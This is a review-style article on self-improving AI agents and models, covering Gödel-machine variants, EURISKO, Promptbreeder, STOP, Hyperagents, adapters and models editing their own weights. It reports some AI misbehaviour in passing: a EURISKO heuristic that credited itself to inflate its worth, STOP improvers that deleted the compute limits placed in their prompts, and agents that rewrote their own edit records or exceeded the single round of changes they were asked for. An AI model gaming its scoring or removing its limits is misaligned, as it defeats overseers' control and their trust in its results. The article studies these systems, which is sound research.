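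Wang and colleagues then ran a longer search with 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The agent's score with GPT-5 mini rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. Because the search had used these tasks, the researchers also tested the agent on SWE-bench Lite, a related set of 300 tasks, after removing the 93 that appear in both sets. The agent solved 40.1% of the remaining 207 tasks, compared with 34.8% for its starting version, so some of the improvement carried over to tasks the search had not used.

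The paper describes the result as human-level design of coding agents, which here means roughly equal to one well-known scaffold on one benchmark. When both used GPT-5 mini, the evolved agent solved about one more of the unseen tasks than SWE-agent, a scaffold built by people. With GPT-5, it also solved about one more than SWE-agent running on Claude 4 Sonnet, the best officially checked entry in September 2025.

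Some agents also changed how they edit themselves. Wang and colleagues found one that had rewritten its program to make several rounds of changes whenever the system prompted it to make one round. Others saved records of their edits and then edited those records, producing files that the researchers found hard to read.

### Giving the editor something to compare

Choosing a better parent does not tell the parent what to change. In the Huxley-Gödel Machine, each edit responds to a single failed task, and one failure can mislead. The bug-fixing agent may have failed because it never runs tests, or because that particular bug was unusually obscure. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, kept the Huxley machine's sampling rules and changed the evidence that an agent receives before it edits itself. Their system uses three kinds of edit:

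- **Clonal mutation** uses the log of one failed task, as before.
- **Reaction-norm mutation** uses logs from the same agent on different tasks, at least one of which it failed. The agent looks for a weakness that explains more than one result.
- **Cross-lineage hybridization** uses logs from two agents in different lineages that attempted the same task. If only one succeeded, the other edits its own code to adopt what worked. If both failed, the agent from the higher-scoring lineage makes the edit.

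Hybridization works by comparing logs from agents in different lineages, not by splicing code from one agent into another. In one case, an agent had learned to treat a project's tests as a precise specification and to copy the expected function names and error messages exactly. It could solve an exercise about chess queens that an agent from another lineage had failed. After the two logs were compared, the failing agent's lineage produced a child that also solved the exercise.

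All these logs come from tests that the search has already run, so the comparisons need no extra testing, but suitable logs are scarce early in a search. Liu and colleagues also added an option to favour tasks that some agent had failed, so that different lineages would attempt the same tasks. They did not use this option in the reported experiments, where they gave those tasks the same weight as any others.

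### A simplified model of the benefit

Liu and colleagues support the design with a mathematical model. It represents an agent as a row of $L$ positions, each either right or wrong. A task depends on $k$ of them, and the agent solves it only if all $k$ are right. If $d$ positions are wrong, the chance of solving a random task is about

$$\left(\frac{L-d}{L}\right)^k$$

The simulations use $L = 100$ and $k = 5$. With these values, an agent with 20 wrong positions solves about 33% of tasks, and one with 10 solves about 59%.

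An edit picks one suspect position and, if that position is wrong, repairs it with probability $s$. A single failure leaves five suspects. If only one is wrong, the chance of a repair is $s/5$. Now suppose the agent fails two tasks because of the same wrong position. The suspects shrink to the positions that both tasks use, and their expected number is

$$1 + \frac{(k-1)^2}{L-1} = 1 + \frac{16}{99} \approx 1.16$$

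The chance of a repair is then at least $0.86s$, more than four times as high. Comparison with a successful agent also helps. If it rules out two of the four positions that are not at fault, three candidates remain and the chance rises to $s/3$.

The argument assumes that few positions cause each failure, that the failures being compared share a cause, that the other agent's log helps narrow down the possible causes, and that the editor can use the comparison. Liu and colleagues state all four assumptions. The shared cause is a strong assumption even within the model. With 20 wrong positions and randomly chosen tasks, two failed tasks share a wrong position only about one time in ten. Shared causes may be more common in real agents, since a poor file-editing tool can spoil many different tasks. But the model also treats the positions as separate, whereas real changes to a program often interact.

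In the simulations, the researchers chose how much comparison improved the edits, making comparative edits between 1 and 2 times as likely to repair a fault as ordinary ones. At a ratio of 1, the Mendel machine performed much like the Huxley machine, and at higher ratios it did better. The simulations show how a better editor would speed up the search, but only experiments on real agents can show whether comparison makes the editor better.

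### Results and ablations

For those experiments, Liu and colleagues gave both machines the same starting agent, 200 tests and 24 new agents. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, throughout. They then froze the agents evolved on Polyglot and tried them on two benchmarks the search had not used. Each score below comes from about 60 tasks.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Huxley | Mendel |
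|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, used in its own search | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot, used in its own search | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, with the agents from Polyglot | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, with the agents from Polyglot | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

The Mendel machine leads by three tasks on SWE-bench Verified and by about nine on Polyglot. The gains on the two new benchmarks suggest that what it learned was not specific to one test.

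The best Polyglot agent also solved 210 of the 225 exercises in the full benchmark, or 93.3%. The paper's headline gain is from 50.8% to 93.3%, but the starting score is on the subset and the final score is on the full benchmark, which includes the exercises used in the search. This overlap does not explain the high final score, because if the agent repeated its earlier score on the search exercises, it also solved about 93% of the roughly 165 others.

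The agent's new way of working is a more likely source of the gain. The starting agent wrote its answer in a single pass. Its descendant, three edits later, read the existing code and tests, wrote down the exact functions and error messages they required, and then wrote a solution. It ran the project's tests and tried up to five times to repair any failures. Liu and colleagues state that agents had no access to private tests or test results during the search, but an agent that can run a project's own tests has a large advantage over one that answers once. So this agent's higher score than GPT-5 on a public leaderboard does not show that the smaller model is the better programmer.

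With DeepSeek-V4-Pro in place of Qwen, the same scaffold reached 96.9% on the full benchmark, but that score reflects a stronger model as well as a better scaffold. The agents evolved on SWE-bench Verified gave a clearer test of transfer. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the starting scaffold solved 45.0% of the 60 tasks, the Huxley scaffold 70.0% and the Mendel scaffold 75.0%. Most of the gain from evolution therefore did not depend on the new kinds of edit.

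The researchers also removed each comparative edit in turn and repeated the Polyglot search. The score fell from 93.2% to 79.7% without reaction-norm mutation, and to 74.6% without hybridization. Liu and colleagues conclude that both contribute. But the version without hybridization scored slightly below the Huxley machine's 77.9%, even though it still had reaction-norm mutation, which the Huxley machine lacks. Either the two kinds of edit work well only in combination, or results vary a lot from run to run. The researchers acknowledge that cost limited the number of repeated searches. When the best of many agents is selected, part of its lead can also be due to chance.

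Liu and colleagues also ran the Mendel machine with Qwen3-Coder-Next, a larger model that specialises in programming but is weaker at general reasoning. The SWE-bench Verified score rose only from 33.3% to 41.7%. They argue that self-improvement depends on diagnosing why an agent failed, not only on writing code. This is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it, because the larger model gained five tasks and the smaller one six. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the smaller model's final score, 78.3% in its tables and 61.7% in its discussion.

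### Rules that the agents could not change

People designed the selection rules in both machines. Wang and colleagues chose the lineage estimate, the exponent of 0.6 and the schedule that narrows the draws. Liu and colleagues kept clonal mutation, with a relative weight of 0.10, and added the two comparative kinds of edit, with a weight of 0.45 each. The formulas stayed fixed as new results changed the archive statistics they used.

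As in the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents could rewrite their own scaffold but not the model's weights. An agent could therefore change how it made edits after the system selected it, as the agent that made several rounds of changes did. It could not change how the system selected parents, which logs it received as evidence or how the system scored its children.

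## Making the improvement procedure itself editable

A fixed procedure for selecting evidence limits what an agent will try. If the procedure shows the bug-fixing agent only the logs of failed tasks, for example, the agent has no reason to look for waste in the tasks it solves. More rounds of editing won't correct this, because the procedure is outside the code that the agent can edit.

A second improver could edit the first, and might change it to read logs of successful tasks too. But people also wrote the second improver, so any gaps in its design limit the first, and adding a third would only move the problem up another level. Letting an improver edit its own program ends this regress. The improver need not stay fixed, although some other part of the system must, since a program needs a computer to run on and usually a model to call.

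### Heuristics that rewrite heuristics

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat tried making the improvement procedure editable at Stanford around 1980. His earlier program, AM, explored mathematics by following heuristics, or rules of thumb. Lenat wrote in his paper *EURISKO* that AM apparently failed in the end because it could not discover new heuristics. He therefore designed its successor, also called EURISKO, to work on the heuristics themselves. It started with a large set of heuristics for finding other heuristics. Even the loop that chose its next task was a record that the program could edit.

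EURISKO stored each concept as a record with labelled slots. One slot held the concept's worth, up to 1,000, and another held the name of its creator. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* describes how this worked when Lenat had the program design fleets of spaceships for the game Traveller. The energy gun started with a worth of 500, which EURISKO eventually lowered to 100. At first, every creator slot held Lenat's name. As the program played, more and more held the name of the heuristic that had produced the concept.

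Rules that can edit everything in a system can also edit the record of their own performance. One of the first heuristics that EURISKO produced soon reached nearly the maximum worth without discovering anything, because it added its own name as a creator whenever another rule made a valuable discovery. Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg, in an Alignment Forum article on EURISKO, note that this would make the program use the heuristic more often. Lenat found such behaviour hard to prevent.

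EURISKO also had help from Lenat, who left it running overnight and in the morning sometimes removed errors and unpromising heuristics or added new ones. He therefore still made some of the judgements about what counted as an improvement.

### Instructions for changing instructions

Language models made it possible to try the same idea with plain text. Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023), in *Promptbreeder*, evolved the instructions that a model reads before each question, which they call task-prompts. A second kind of instruction, the mutation-prompt, tells the model how to rewrite a task-prompt. One example is "Make a variant of the prompt." The mutation-prompts evolve too:

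$$P' = \mathrm{LLM}(M + P), \qquad M' = \mathrm{LLM}(H + M)$$

Here $P$ is a task-prompt, $M$ is a mutation-prompt, and the plus sign joins two texts. $H$ is a third instruction, which asks the model to summarise and improve the mutation-prompt. $H$ itself never changes, so Promptbreeder can revise its mutation-prompts but not the instruction it uses to revise them.

The system keeps 50 units, each usually containing two task-prompts and a mutation-prompt. It pairs the units at random, compares their scores on 100 training questions, and replaces the loser with a mutated copy of the winner. After 20 to 30 generations with Google's PaLM 2-L model, the best prompt scored 83.9% on a test of school mathematics. OPRO, a similar method with a single fixed mutation-prompt, scored 80.2%. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the value of evolving mutation-prompts.

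When Fernando and colleagues removed any of the self-referential steps, results got worse in nearly all cases. The most useful of these steps was rewording the task-prompts at the start, before any evolution.

A mutation-prompt can spread without being useful, because the tournament scores only the task-prompts. If a poor mutation-prompt belongs to the same unit as a strong task-prompt, the system copies both. When Fernando and colleagues analysed a run, they counted how often each mutation-prompt produced a better task-prompt, but the selection rule did not use that count.

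### An improver applied to its own code

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) removed the need for a separate top level. Its improver is a short program that takes another program as input, uses a language model to generate possible improvements, tests them and returns the best. Since the improver is itself a program, it can also take its own code as input.

To do this it needs a score for improvers. Let $u$ be the score for a task, $s$ a first attempt at a solution, $L$ the language model and $D$ a set of practice tasks. The score of an improver $I$ is the average score of the solutions that it improves:

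$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,s)\in D} u\big(I(u,s,L)\big)$$

Each round then produces the next improver:

$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u},\, I_{t-1},\, L)$$

The previous improver appears twice on the right, once as the editor and once as the code to edit.

The main test used rows of ten bits. Each row was labeled according to whether the number of 1s in certain hidden positions, the same for every row, was odd or even. Some labels were wrong, and the program had to predict the correct labels of new rows. With GPT-4, the average test score rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement, although scores sometimes fell during individual runs.

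Weaker models made the improver worse. With GPT-3.5, the average score fell, and only 3 of 25 runs gained 3% or more, even though the first improver scored higher with GPT-3.5 (65%) than with GPT-4 (61%). GPT-3.5 often had reasonable ideas but implemented them badly. One of its improvers changed random pieces of text in a program, with a low probability per line. This could leave a short solution working, but it broke the improver's own code, which was longer. With Mixtral, an open model, scores fell more slowly, partly because it mostly made small, harmless changes such as rewording the prompt.

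STOP keeps only one improver at a time, so an improver damaged by a bad edit makes the edits in the next round, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine without its archive. With an archive, less capable models may be able to improve their own scaffolds, and the Mendel machine has since done this with an open model.

With GPT-4, the improver found several known search methods. The most common was to keep a list of the best attempts and build on each of them. Zelikman and colleagues tried one of the better improvers on five new tasks without further changes, and it beat the original on all five. On 3-SAT, a puzzle in which true-or-false values must satisfy a list of conditions, the score rose from 21.2% to 75.1%. On a problem of assigning facilities to locations, it rose only from 20.6% to 22.1%.

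These results show that the improver got better at improving solutions to other problems, but not that it got better at improving itself, which Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge is a different skill. They also say that STOP is not full recursive self-improvement, because the language model does not change. At first they wrote the limits on computing time and function calls into the improver's prompt, but later versions of the improver deleted them, so they moved the limits to the description of the score, which the improver could not edit.

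### One program for both jobs

Jenny Zhang, first author on the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, returned to the regress in a project at Meta. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the overlap between its test and its self-editing, which are both programming tasks. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that other kinds of work lack this overlap, so an agent that gets better at writing poetry doesn't necessarily get better at editing code.

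A hyperagent combines a task agent and a meta agent in a single Python program, whereas ADAS kept them separate. The hyperagent's meta agent can edit both agents, including the code and prompts that determine how it edits.

The first hyperagent is very simple. Its task agent sends the task to a frozen model once and returns the reply. Its meta agent has a command line and a file editor. It knows where to find the program and earlier test results, and how many rounds remain. Its instruction is one line telling it to modify any part of the code. The system then repeats this cycle:

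1. It draws a parent from the archive. The odds work much as in the Darwin machine, but the formula compares each score with the average of the three best agents instead of a fixed 50%. This lets the rule adjust as scores rise.
2. The parent's meta agent edits a copy of the whole program.
3. The new program attempts a few training tasks, and attempts the rest only if it does well enough.
4. If the new program runs, it enters the archive with its score. When the system later draws it as a parent, its own meta agent does the editing.

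Zhang and colleagues used four kinds of task, with separate test tasks for the final scores.

| Domain | What the task agent does | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Solves Polyglot programming exercises | Share solved |
| Paper review | Predicts whether a conference accepted a machine-learning paper | Share predicted correctly |
| Robot reward design | Writes a formula for training a simulated four-legged robot | How well the trained robot does its task |
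| Mathematics grading | Gives a solution to an Olympiad-level problem 0, 1, 6 or 7 points | Share that match an expert's grade |

Scores are medians over five runs of each method. In coding, 80 rounds raised the score of the system with an editable improver from 0.084 to 0.267 on the full Polyglot benchmark. The original Darwin machine had gone from 0.142 to 0.307. The editable improver brought no clear advantage there, but it did about as well as a system people had designed for coding.

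### Paper review and robot training

The next experiment combined paper review with robot reward design in the same runs, each lasting 100 rounds. In the robot tasks, the agent wrote a reward function, which is a formula that scores the robot's movements. A separate training program then taught the robot to score well. The robot had to learn to walk forward during the search and to raise its body as high as possible in the final test.

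Zhang and colleagues compared hyperagents with the original Darwin machine and with a version of it whose fixed instructions they had rewritten to suit the new tasks. They also tested two versions of the hyperagent system, each with one feature removed. In one, the first meta agent did all the editing. The other had no archive, so each new agent replaced the last. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals for the medians.

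| Method | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| First hyperagent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| First meta agent does all the editing | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Original Darwin machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin machine customised by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
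| Existing solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review exaggerates the improvement. The first agent scored zero because its answers were not in the required format, so part of the gain came from learning the format. In one recorded case, an agent that accepted 99% of the papers was right 49% of the time, so random guessing in the correct format would score about 0.5. The final score is about 0.2 higher than that and 0.08 higher than the existing AI reviewer's. The score also measures agreement with past decisions rather than the quality of a review, and the model may have seen some of those decisions in training.

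The formatting fault also affects the comparison with a fixed meta agent. The fixed version's paper-review scores stayed far below 0.5, so it seems to have failed mostly at producing valid answers. The fault may also have lowered its robot score, because an agent that failed the first few tasks in one domain was not tested on the full set in either. The result is good evidence that the first meta agent was a poor improver, but weaker evidence that any fixed improver must be poor.

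*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), a later paper, reports that both reduced versions made near-zero progress in both domains. This understates progress on the robot task, where the score rose from 0.060 to 0.213 with the first meta agent doing all the editing, about half of the full system's gain.

The hand-customised Darwin machine is a more demanding comparison because its fixed improver was competent. Hyperagents had higher medians in both domains, but neither difference was statistically significant. If the researchers' test compared five runs with five runs, a difference could be significant only if the same system scored higher in all five pairs, so the experiment could easily miss a modest advantage. It does show that an editable improver can, without manual adaptation, do about as well as one that people adapt to each domain.

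The hyperagents' rewards also nearly always made the robot jump, while those from the customised Darwin machine often left it standing. The obvious reward for raising the body is its current height, which teaches the robot to stand as tall as it can and scores 0.348. Jumping scores higher, but the robot has to crouch first, so a reward for height alone doesn't lead to it.

### Measuring the ability to improve

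To measure directly how good an agent is at improving agents, Zhang and colleagues freeze a meta agent $M$, give it a task agent $A$ and let it produce $k$ new task agents from $A$ and its descendants. They define improvement@k, or imp@k, as

$$\mathrm{imp@}k = \max_{A' \in \mathcal{A}^{(k)}} E(A') - E(A)$$

where $\mathcal{A}^{(k)}$ is the set of new task agents and $E$ is the test score. In practice, the researchers choose the best new agent on validation tasks and then report its score on test tasks. If $A$ scores 0.20 and the best of 50 new agents scores 0.55, imp@50 is 0.35. Freezing $M$ matters because otherwise the result would also depend on how well it improves itself along the way.

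The measure gives a gain from 0.7 to 0.8 the same weight as a gain from 0.0 to 0.1, although the first is usually harder to achieve. It is therefore most useful for comparing meta agents that start with equally good task agents.

### What transferred to mathematics grading

To test whether meta agents had learned something general about improvement, Zhang and colleagues took one hyperagent from each of the five runs on paper review and robots and tried it on mathematics grading, a task the agents had never seen.

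They selected these hyperagents by the progress of their descendants. For each descendant, they took its gain in score over the candidate and multiplied it by 0.6 for every generation between them. They then averaged the results. Suppose a candidate scores 0.50 and has two children, scoring 0.60 and 0.45, and a grandchild scoring 0.70. Its growth score is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.6 \;-\; 0.05 \times 0.6 \;+\; 0.20 \times 0.36}{3} = 0.034$$

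Unlike the Huxley machine's estimate, the growth score counts only changes from the founder's level, so a strong founder does not raise its lineage's score. A lineage with a poor founder may even score higher, because it has more room for gains.

The researchers then separated the two parts of each hyperagent by undoing the edits to one and keeping the edits to the other. The meta agent stayed frozen for 50 rounds in every condition.

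| Part transferred | imp@50 in each of the five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.000 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.630 |

The transfer result is the strongest evidence in the paper that the improvers themselves got better. All five runs with only the meta agent transferred reached at least 0.55, while no run with neither the meta agent nor the task agent transferred exceeded 0.13. The task agents cannot explain the difference, because the runs with only the meta agent transferred began with the original task agent. Agents from the customised Darwin machine showed no such benefit, with a median imp@50 of 0.0.

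It is harder to judge how much the meta agents had learned, because the first task agent again scored zero for answering in the wrong format, and part of the 0.620 came from fixing that. The transferred meta agents could turn this broken grader into one nearly as good as ProofAutoGrader, a detailed grading prompt written by people, which scored 0.670 on the same test. The first meta agent usually could not get the grader working.

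A simple change might account for much of this. The first meta agent's instruction is to modify the code, with no mention of studying the test results first. Some evolved meta agents gather those results and put a summary in their own instructions, which makes them likely to notice that every answer is invalid. Comparing them with a meta agent whose handwritten instructions included advice to study the results would show how much else the evolved ones had learned.

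### The tools that the meta agents wrote

Zhang and colleagues attribute the transfer mainly to general tools that the meta agents added to themselves. One is a performance tracker, code that records each generation's number, domain, score and time. It measures the recent trend by taking the average of the latest five scores and subtracting the average of the five before them, so a positive result means that scores are rising. It gives no figure until it has at least ten records.

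Another tool is a memory file, where a meta agent saves notes for its successors. In one note from the paper-review task, a meta agent recorded that generation 55 was right on 63% of papers but rejected too many good ones, while generation 64 was right on 61% and made more balanced decisions. It proposed combining their strengths. In a later note, a meta agent recorded that generation 66 had fallen to 52% and was accepting 94% of papers, which it attributed to excessive corrections in generation 65. The next edit added explicit reasons for rejection and made rejection the default for borderline papers.

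Some meta agents also wrote checks for one-sided answers, such as accepting almost everything. Others varied their instructions with the number of rounds left. The instructions suggested fundamental changes to the agent when more than five rounds remained, and bug fixes and cautious adjustments near the end.

Nobody had asked for any of these tools, and they could all be useful in other domains. But the evidence that they caused the transfer is indirect, because it comes from reading the code. The explanation could be tested by deleting the memory or the tracker from a transferred meta agent and measuring imp@50 again.

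### Whether the gains build on each other

A better improver is more valuable if its advantage grows as it keeps editing itself. In a further experiment, the transferred hyperagents ran for 200 rounds on mathematics grading with their meta agents no longer frozen. They reached a median of 0.640, compared with 0.610 for runs that started from the first hyperagent, but the difference was not significant. The latter runs had largely caught up, so the main benefit of the transfer was probably speed.

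The earlier transfer test is another reason for caution. With both parts transferred and the meta agent frozen, the best agents reached a median of 0.630 after 50 rounds. With 200 rounds and a meta agent that could keep changing, the median was only 0.010 higher.

Zhang and colleagues reasonably argue that gains get harder at higher scores. They also used a transferred meta agent to try to improve ProofAutoGrader. After 200 rounds, the best version scored 0.700, up from 0.670. On the full benchmark, which includes the tasks used in the search, accuracy rose from 0.561 to 0.601. Much of the improvement came from recognising partly correct solutions, which ProofAutoGrader too often marked as completely right or wrong. This shows that the method can improve a good system as well as repair a broken one.

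In these experiments, improvement levelled off within a few hundred rounds. Zhang and colleagues suggest the fixed tasks and scores may have caused this, and say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

### What stayed outside the editable program

A hyperagent could change the prompts, tools, memory, error handling and order of steps in its program. It could also change how many times it called the model, within a time limit. Rounds therefore didn't all use the same amount of computing, and methods given the same number of rounds may not have had equal resources. A 100-round run on paper review and robots used about 84 million tokens, including 33 million for editing.

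The model, the tasks, the evaluator and the number of rounds stayed fixed, as did the rule for choosing parents, except in one side experiment. Zhang and colleagues did this for safety, to stop agents from gaming the evaluation and to keep the runs comparable. They point out that every real system has some parts it cannot change, if only its hardware and its objective. Making the meta agent editable leaves fewer parts fixed but does not eliminate them.

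In the side experiment, hyperagents could also rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which was purely random at first. The agent most recently added to the archive chose the next parents, using whatever rule its code contained. The scores below are averages over paper review and robot reward design, again as medians of five runs.

| How the system chose parents | Test score |
|---|---|
| First hyperagent, before any search | 0.030 |
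| At random throughout | 0.428 |
| By a rule that the agents could edit | 0.491 |
| By the researchers' rule | 0.532 |

None of the differences between the three methods was significant. Even random choice produced about four-fifths of the gain from the researchers' rule, so a better rule had limited room to help.

In every run, the agents soon replaced random choice with a version of a standard method called upper confidence bound. It adds a bonus to each agent's score:

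$$\text{score} + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N+1)}{n+1}}$$

Here $n$ is the agent's number of children, $N$ is the total number of children and $c$ sets the size of the bonus. An agent with nine children gets about a third of the bonus of an agent with none, so the rule gives agents with few children a chance. Later versions added bonuses for diversity and recent work, and some explored more widely when progress slowed.

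Zhang and colleagues think this growing complexity made the rules too sensitive to their settings. The experiment's design may also have held the rules back, because agents could edit them but the system had no test for which one worked best. A new agent took over parent selection because it was the latest, whether or not its selection rule was any good. Its test score measured how well it reviewed papers and trained robots, so a better selection rule did not directly raise that score.

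## Changing the network: added modules, edited weights and retrained successors

A hyperagent could rewrite its own improvement procedure, but a model with fixed weights still wrote every edit. Removing that limit requires changing the network. Developers can add modules, edit the existing weights or train a successor, and language models now do some of this work.

### Adapters

Developers usually change a network by gradient descent. A training program calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the model's errors, adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce those errors, and repeats this many times. For a large model this takes a lot of memory, and training for each new task produces another full set of weights to store.

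An adapter is a small set of extra weights that training can adjust while the original ones stay frozen. A widely used kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2021. Most of a network's weights sit in large matrices. In place of a matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, a network with a LoRA adapter uses

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

Here $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $\alpha$ is a fixed number that sets the adapter's strength. The rank $r$ is small, often 8 or 16. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16,777,216 weights. An adapter of rank 8 adds $8 \times (4{,}096 + 4{,}096) = 65{,}536$ weights, about 0.4% of that number.

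$B$ starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins. Removing the adapter restores the original model. Developers can also add $BA$ to $W$ permanently, after which the model runs at its original speed. The low rank limits the adapter to shifting the matrix's output along at most $r$ independent directions.

An ordinary adapter gives the model no part in its own modification. People choose the examples, and gradient descent works out the numbers.

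### Experts, merged models and code layers

Some networks contain experts, which are parallel sub-networks within a layer. A small router selects a few of them to process each piece of text. Developers can add an expert for a new subject and train it while the old ones stay frozen. The router then has to learn when to use the new expert, much as an agent has to recognize when a stored skill fits the job.

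Model merging combines networks that already exist. If two models share a design and descend from the same parent, the simplest merge takes a weighted average of each pair of corresponding weights:

$$w = \lambda w_1 + (1-\lambda)\,w_2$$

The best value of $\lambda$ may differ from layer to layer, and no formula gives it in advance. Evolutionary merging searches for it the way AlphaEvolve searches for programs. Takuya Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI used this method to combine a Japanese language model with models trained for mathematics, and the merged model was better at mathematics in Japanese than any of its parents. The search needs no gradients, but it can only recombine what the parents learned in earlier training.

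A more unusual module is a piece of program code inside the network. doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes an AI agent that watches a network during training, looks for what the network fails to learn, and writes small programs that become new layers. One network learned to carry out classical algorithms on inputs of certain sizes but failed on the sizes in between. The code layers raised its accuracy on the in-between sizes from 33% to 79%.

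In another experiment, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acted as the agent for itself. Its accuracy on two mathematics contests rose from 64% to 71% with a code layer that reads its hidden states, the numbers its layers produce. Yao (2026), in *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?*, classifies an inference-time method from doubleAI as a wrapper around the running model that leaves its weights unchanged. On that reading, a module of this kind resembles a tool in a scaffold, except that it acts on the model's internal numbers instead of its text. The accuracy figures come from the company itself.

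### A model that writes its own training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT, describes SEAL, a method in which a language model helps direct its own training. In one task, the model reads a passage and writes a self-edit, a set of notes that restate the passage and state its implications. A training program fine-tunes an adapter on the notes, and the model must then answer questions about the passage without seeing it. In another task, the model also uses the self-edit to choose training settings such as the learning rate.

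The model first has to learn to write useful self-edits. It writes several for each passage, and the system trains the model on each one and tests the result. Further training then makes the model more likely to write self-edits like those that worked. After this practice, the model answered more questions correctly when it trained on its self-edits than when it trained on the passage alone.

SEAL therefore changes the part of the system that writes later changes, which AlphaEvolve and ADAS do not. But Fan, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* that gradient descent still turns a self-edit into new weights. People wrote that training procedure and the test, and SEAL cannot edit either. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the system has to train and test an adapter to judge a single self-edit. When Zweiger and colleagues applied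 many updates in succession, the model lost some of what it had learned from the early passages.

### A frontier model edits a small one

In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues described a more direct method, weight-space programming, in an MIT blog post. A general-purpose language model reads a network's weights and edits them towards a goal stated in ordinary language, without gradient descent. They used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to edit networks including Qwen3.5-0.8B, an open model with 0.8 billion weights.

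As a model processes text, each layer produces a hidden state for each token. A direction is a particular pattern across the numbers in that list. If $u$ is a direction of length one and $W$ is a matrix through which a layer writes its output, then

$$W \leftarrow W - \alpha\, u u^{\top} W$$

removes a fraction $\alpha$ of that pattern from what the layer writes. The change has the same form as a LoRA adapter of rank 1, but the editor computes $u$ from measurements instead of training it.

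Astra traced many of the small model's failures to one direction and removed it from two layers. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) reports that the edit changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total, and raised the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 7.9% to 48.1%.

This large gain from a small change depends on the model's main fault, its tendency to get stuck repeating itself. *Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the unedited model failed to finish about 90% of the test questions, even with a limit of 32,000 tokens. Almost all the questions that the model got right only after an edit were ones it had never finished before. An edit that breaks the repetition lets the model complete mathematics that it could largely do already. Astra could not improve Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely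 repeats itself.

Ling and colleagues also retested the two edits that the MIT group had published. The one described above scored 49.5% on MATH-500, which confirms the result. The simpler one, which sets 256 columns of a matrix to zero, scored 13.8%, no better than the 14.0% from the best of 352 random edits.

### A session on one's own weights

Takehi and colleagues left open whether a model could edit itself. Fan and colleagues tested this with Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights. At the start of a session, the model receives its graded answers to 256 practice problems in mathematics, with a summary of how it failed. It then works in turns. In each turn it writes a short explanation and takes one of three actions:

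- It runs Python code that reads its weights or replaces some of them.
- It requests answers to practice problems from the unedited weights, the edited weights or both.
- It reads the hidden states that the weights produce on texts of its choice.

A session allows 20 runs of the network and 200 runs of code. The Python environment switches gradients off and refuses any code that computes them, runs an optimiser, loads a model or uses the internet, so the code the model writes must produce every new value. The environment also rejects edits to the layers that convert text to numbers and back, and edits that multiply a whole matrix by one number, because those could act like a change in how randomly the model picks words.

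The model judges an edit with a paired test, in which the unedited and edited weights answer the same problems with the same random seeds. Suppose there are $m$ problems with $n$ answers each, and $g_{ij}$ is 1 if answer $j$ to problem $i$ is correct and 0 otherwise. With the superscripts 0 and 1 for the unedited and edited weights, the measured gain is

$$\hat{\delta} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d_i, \qquad d_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(g^{1}_{ij} - g^{0}_{ij}\right)$$

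If the unedited weights solve a problem in three of eight attempts and the edited weights solve it in five, $d_i$ for that problem is 0.25. A problem's difficulty affects both sets of weights equally, so a paired test can detect a smaller gain than two separate tests could. The report to the model includes a standard error based on how much the $d_i$ vary.

Fan and colleagues reset the editor to its original weights before each of its replies, and its edits affect only the runs it requests. The next session also starts from the original weights, even if the previous one produced a better model, so an improved model never makes the next edit.

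### Eight sessions

In an early session, the model submitted an edit that raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 58.3%. The edit removed 5% of one direction from two matrices in layer 8. The model had first tried editing later layers, without any gain. Fan and colleagues then added a safeguard. When the model selects an edit to keep, the system tests it once on 256 practice problems that were unavailable during the session. The model receives the result and then either submits or withdraws the edit.

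The researchers report all of the first eight sessions under this rule. The final test used 490 new problems with eight answers each, and they chose the problems, the statistical test and its threshold in advance.

| Session | Gain on the reserved problems | Decision | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | – | – | 57.2% |
| 1 | 2.5 points | Submitted | 57.8% |
| 2 | 6.6 points | Submitted | 61.3% |
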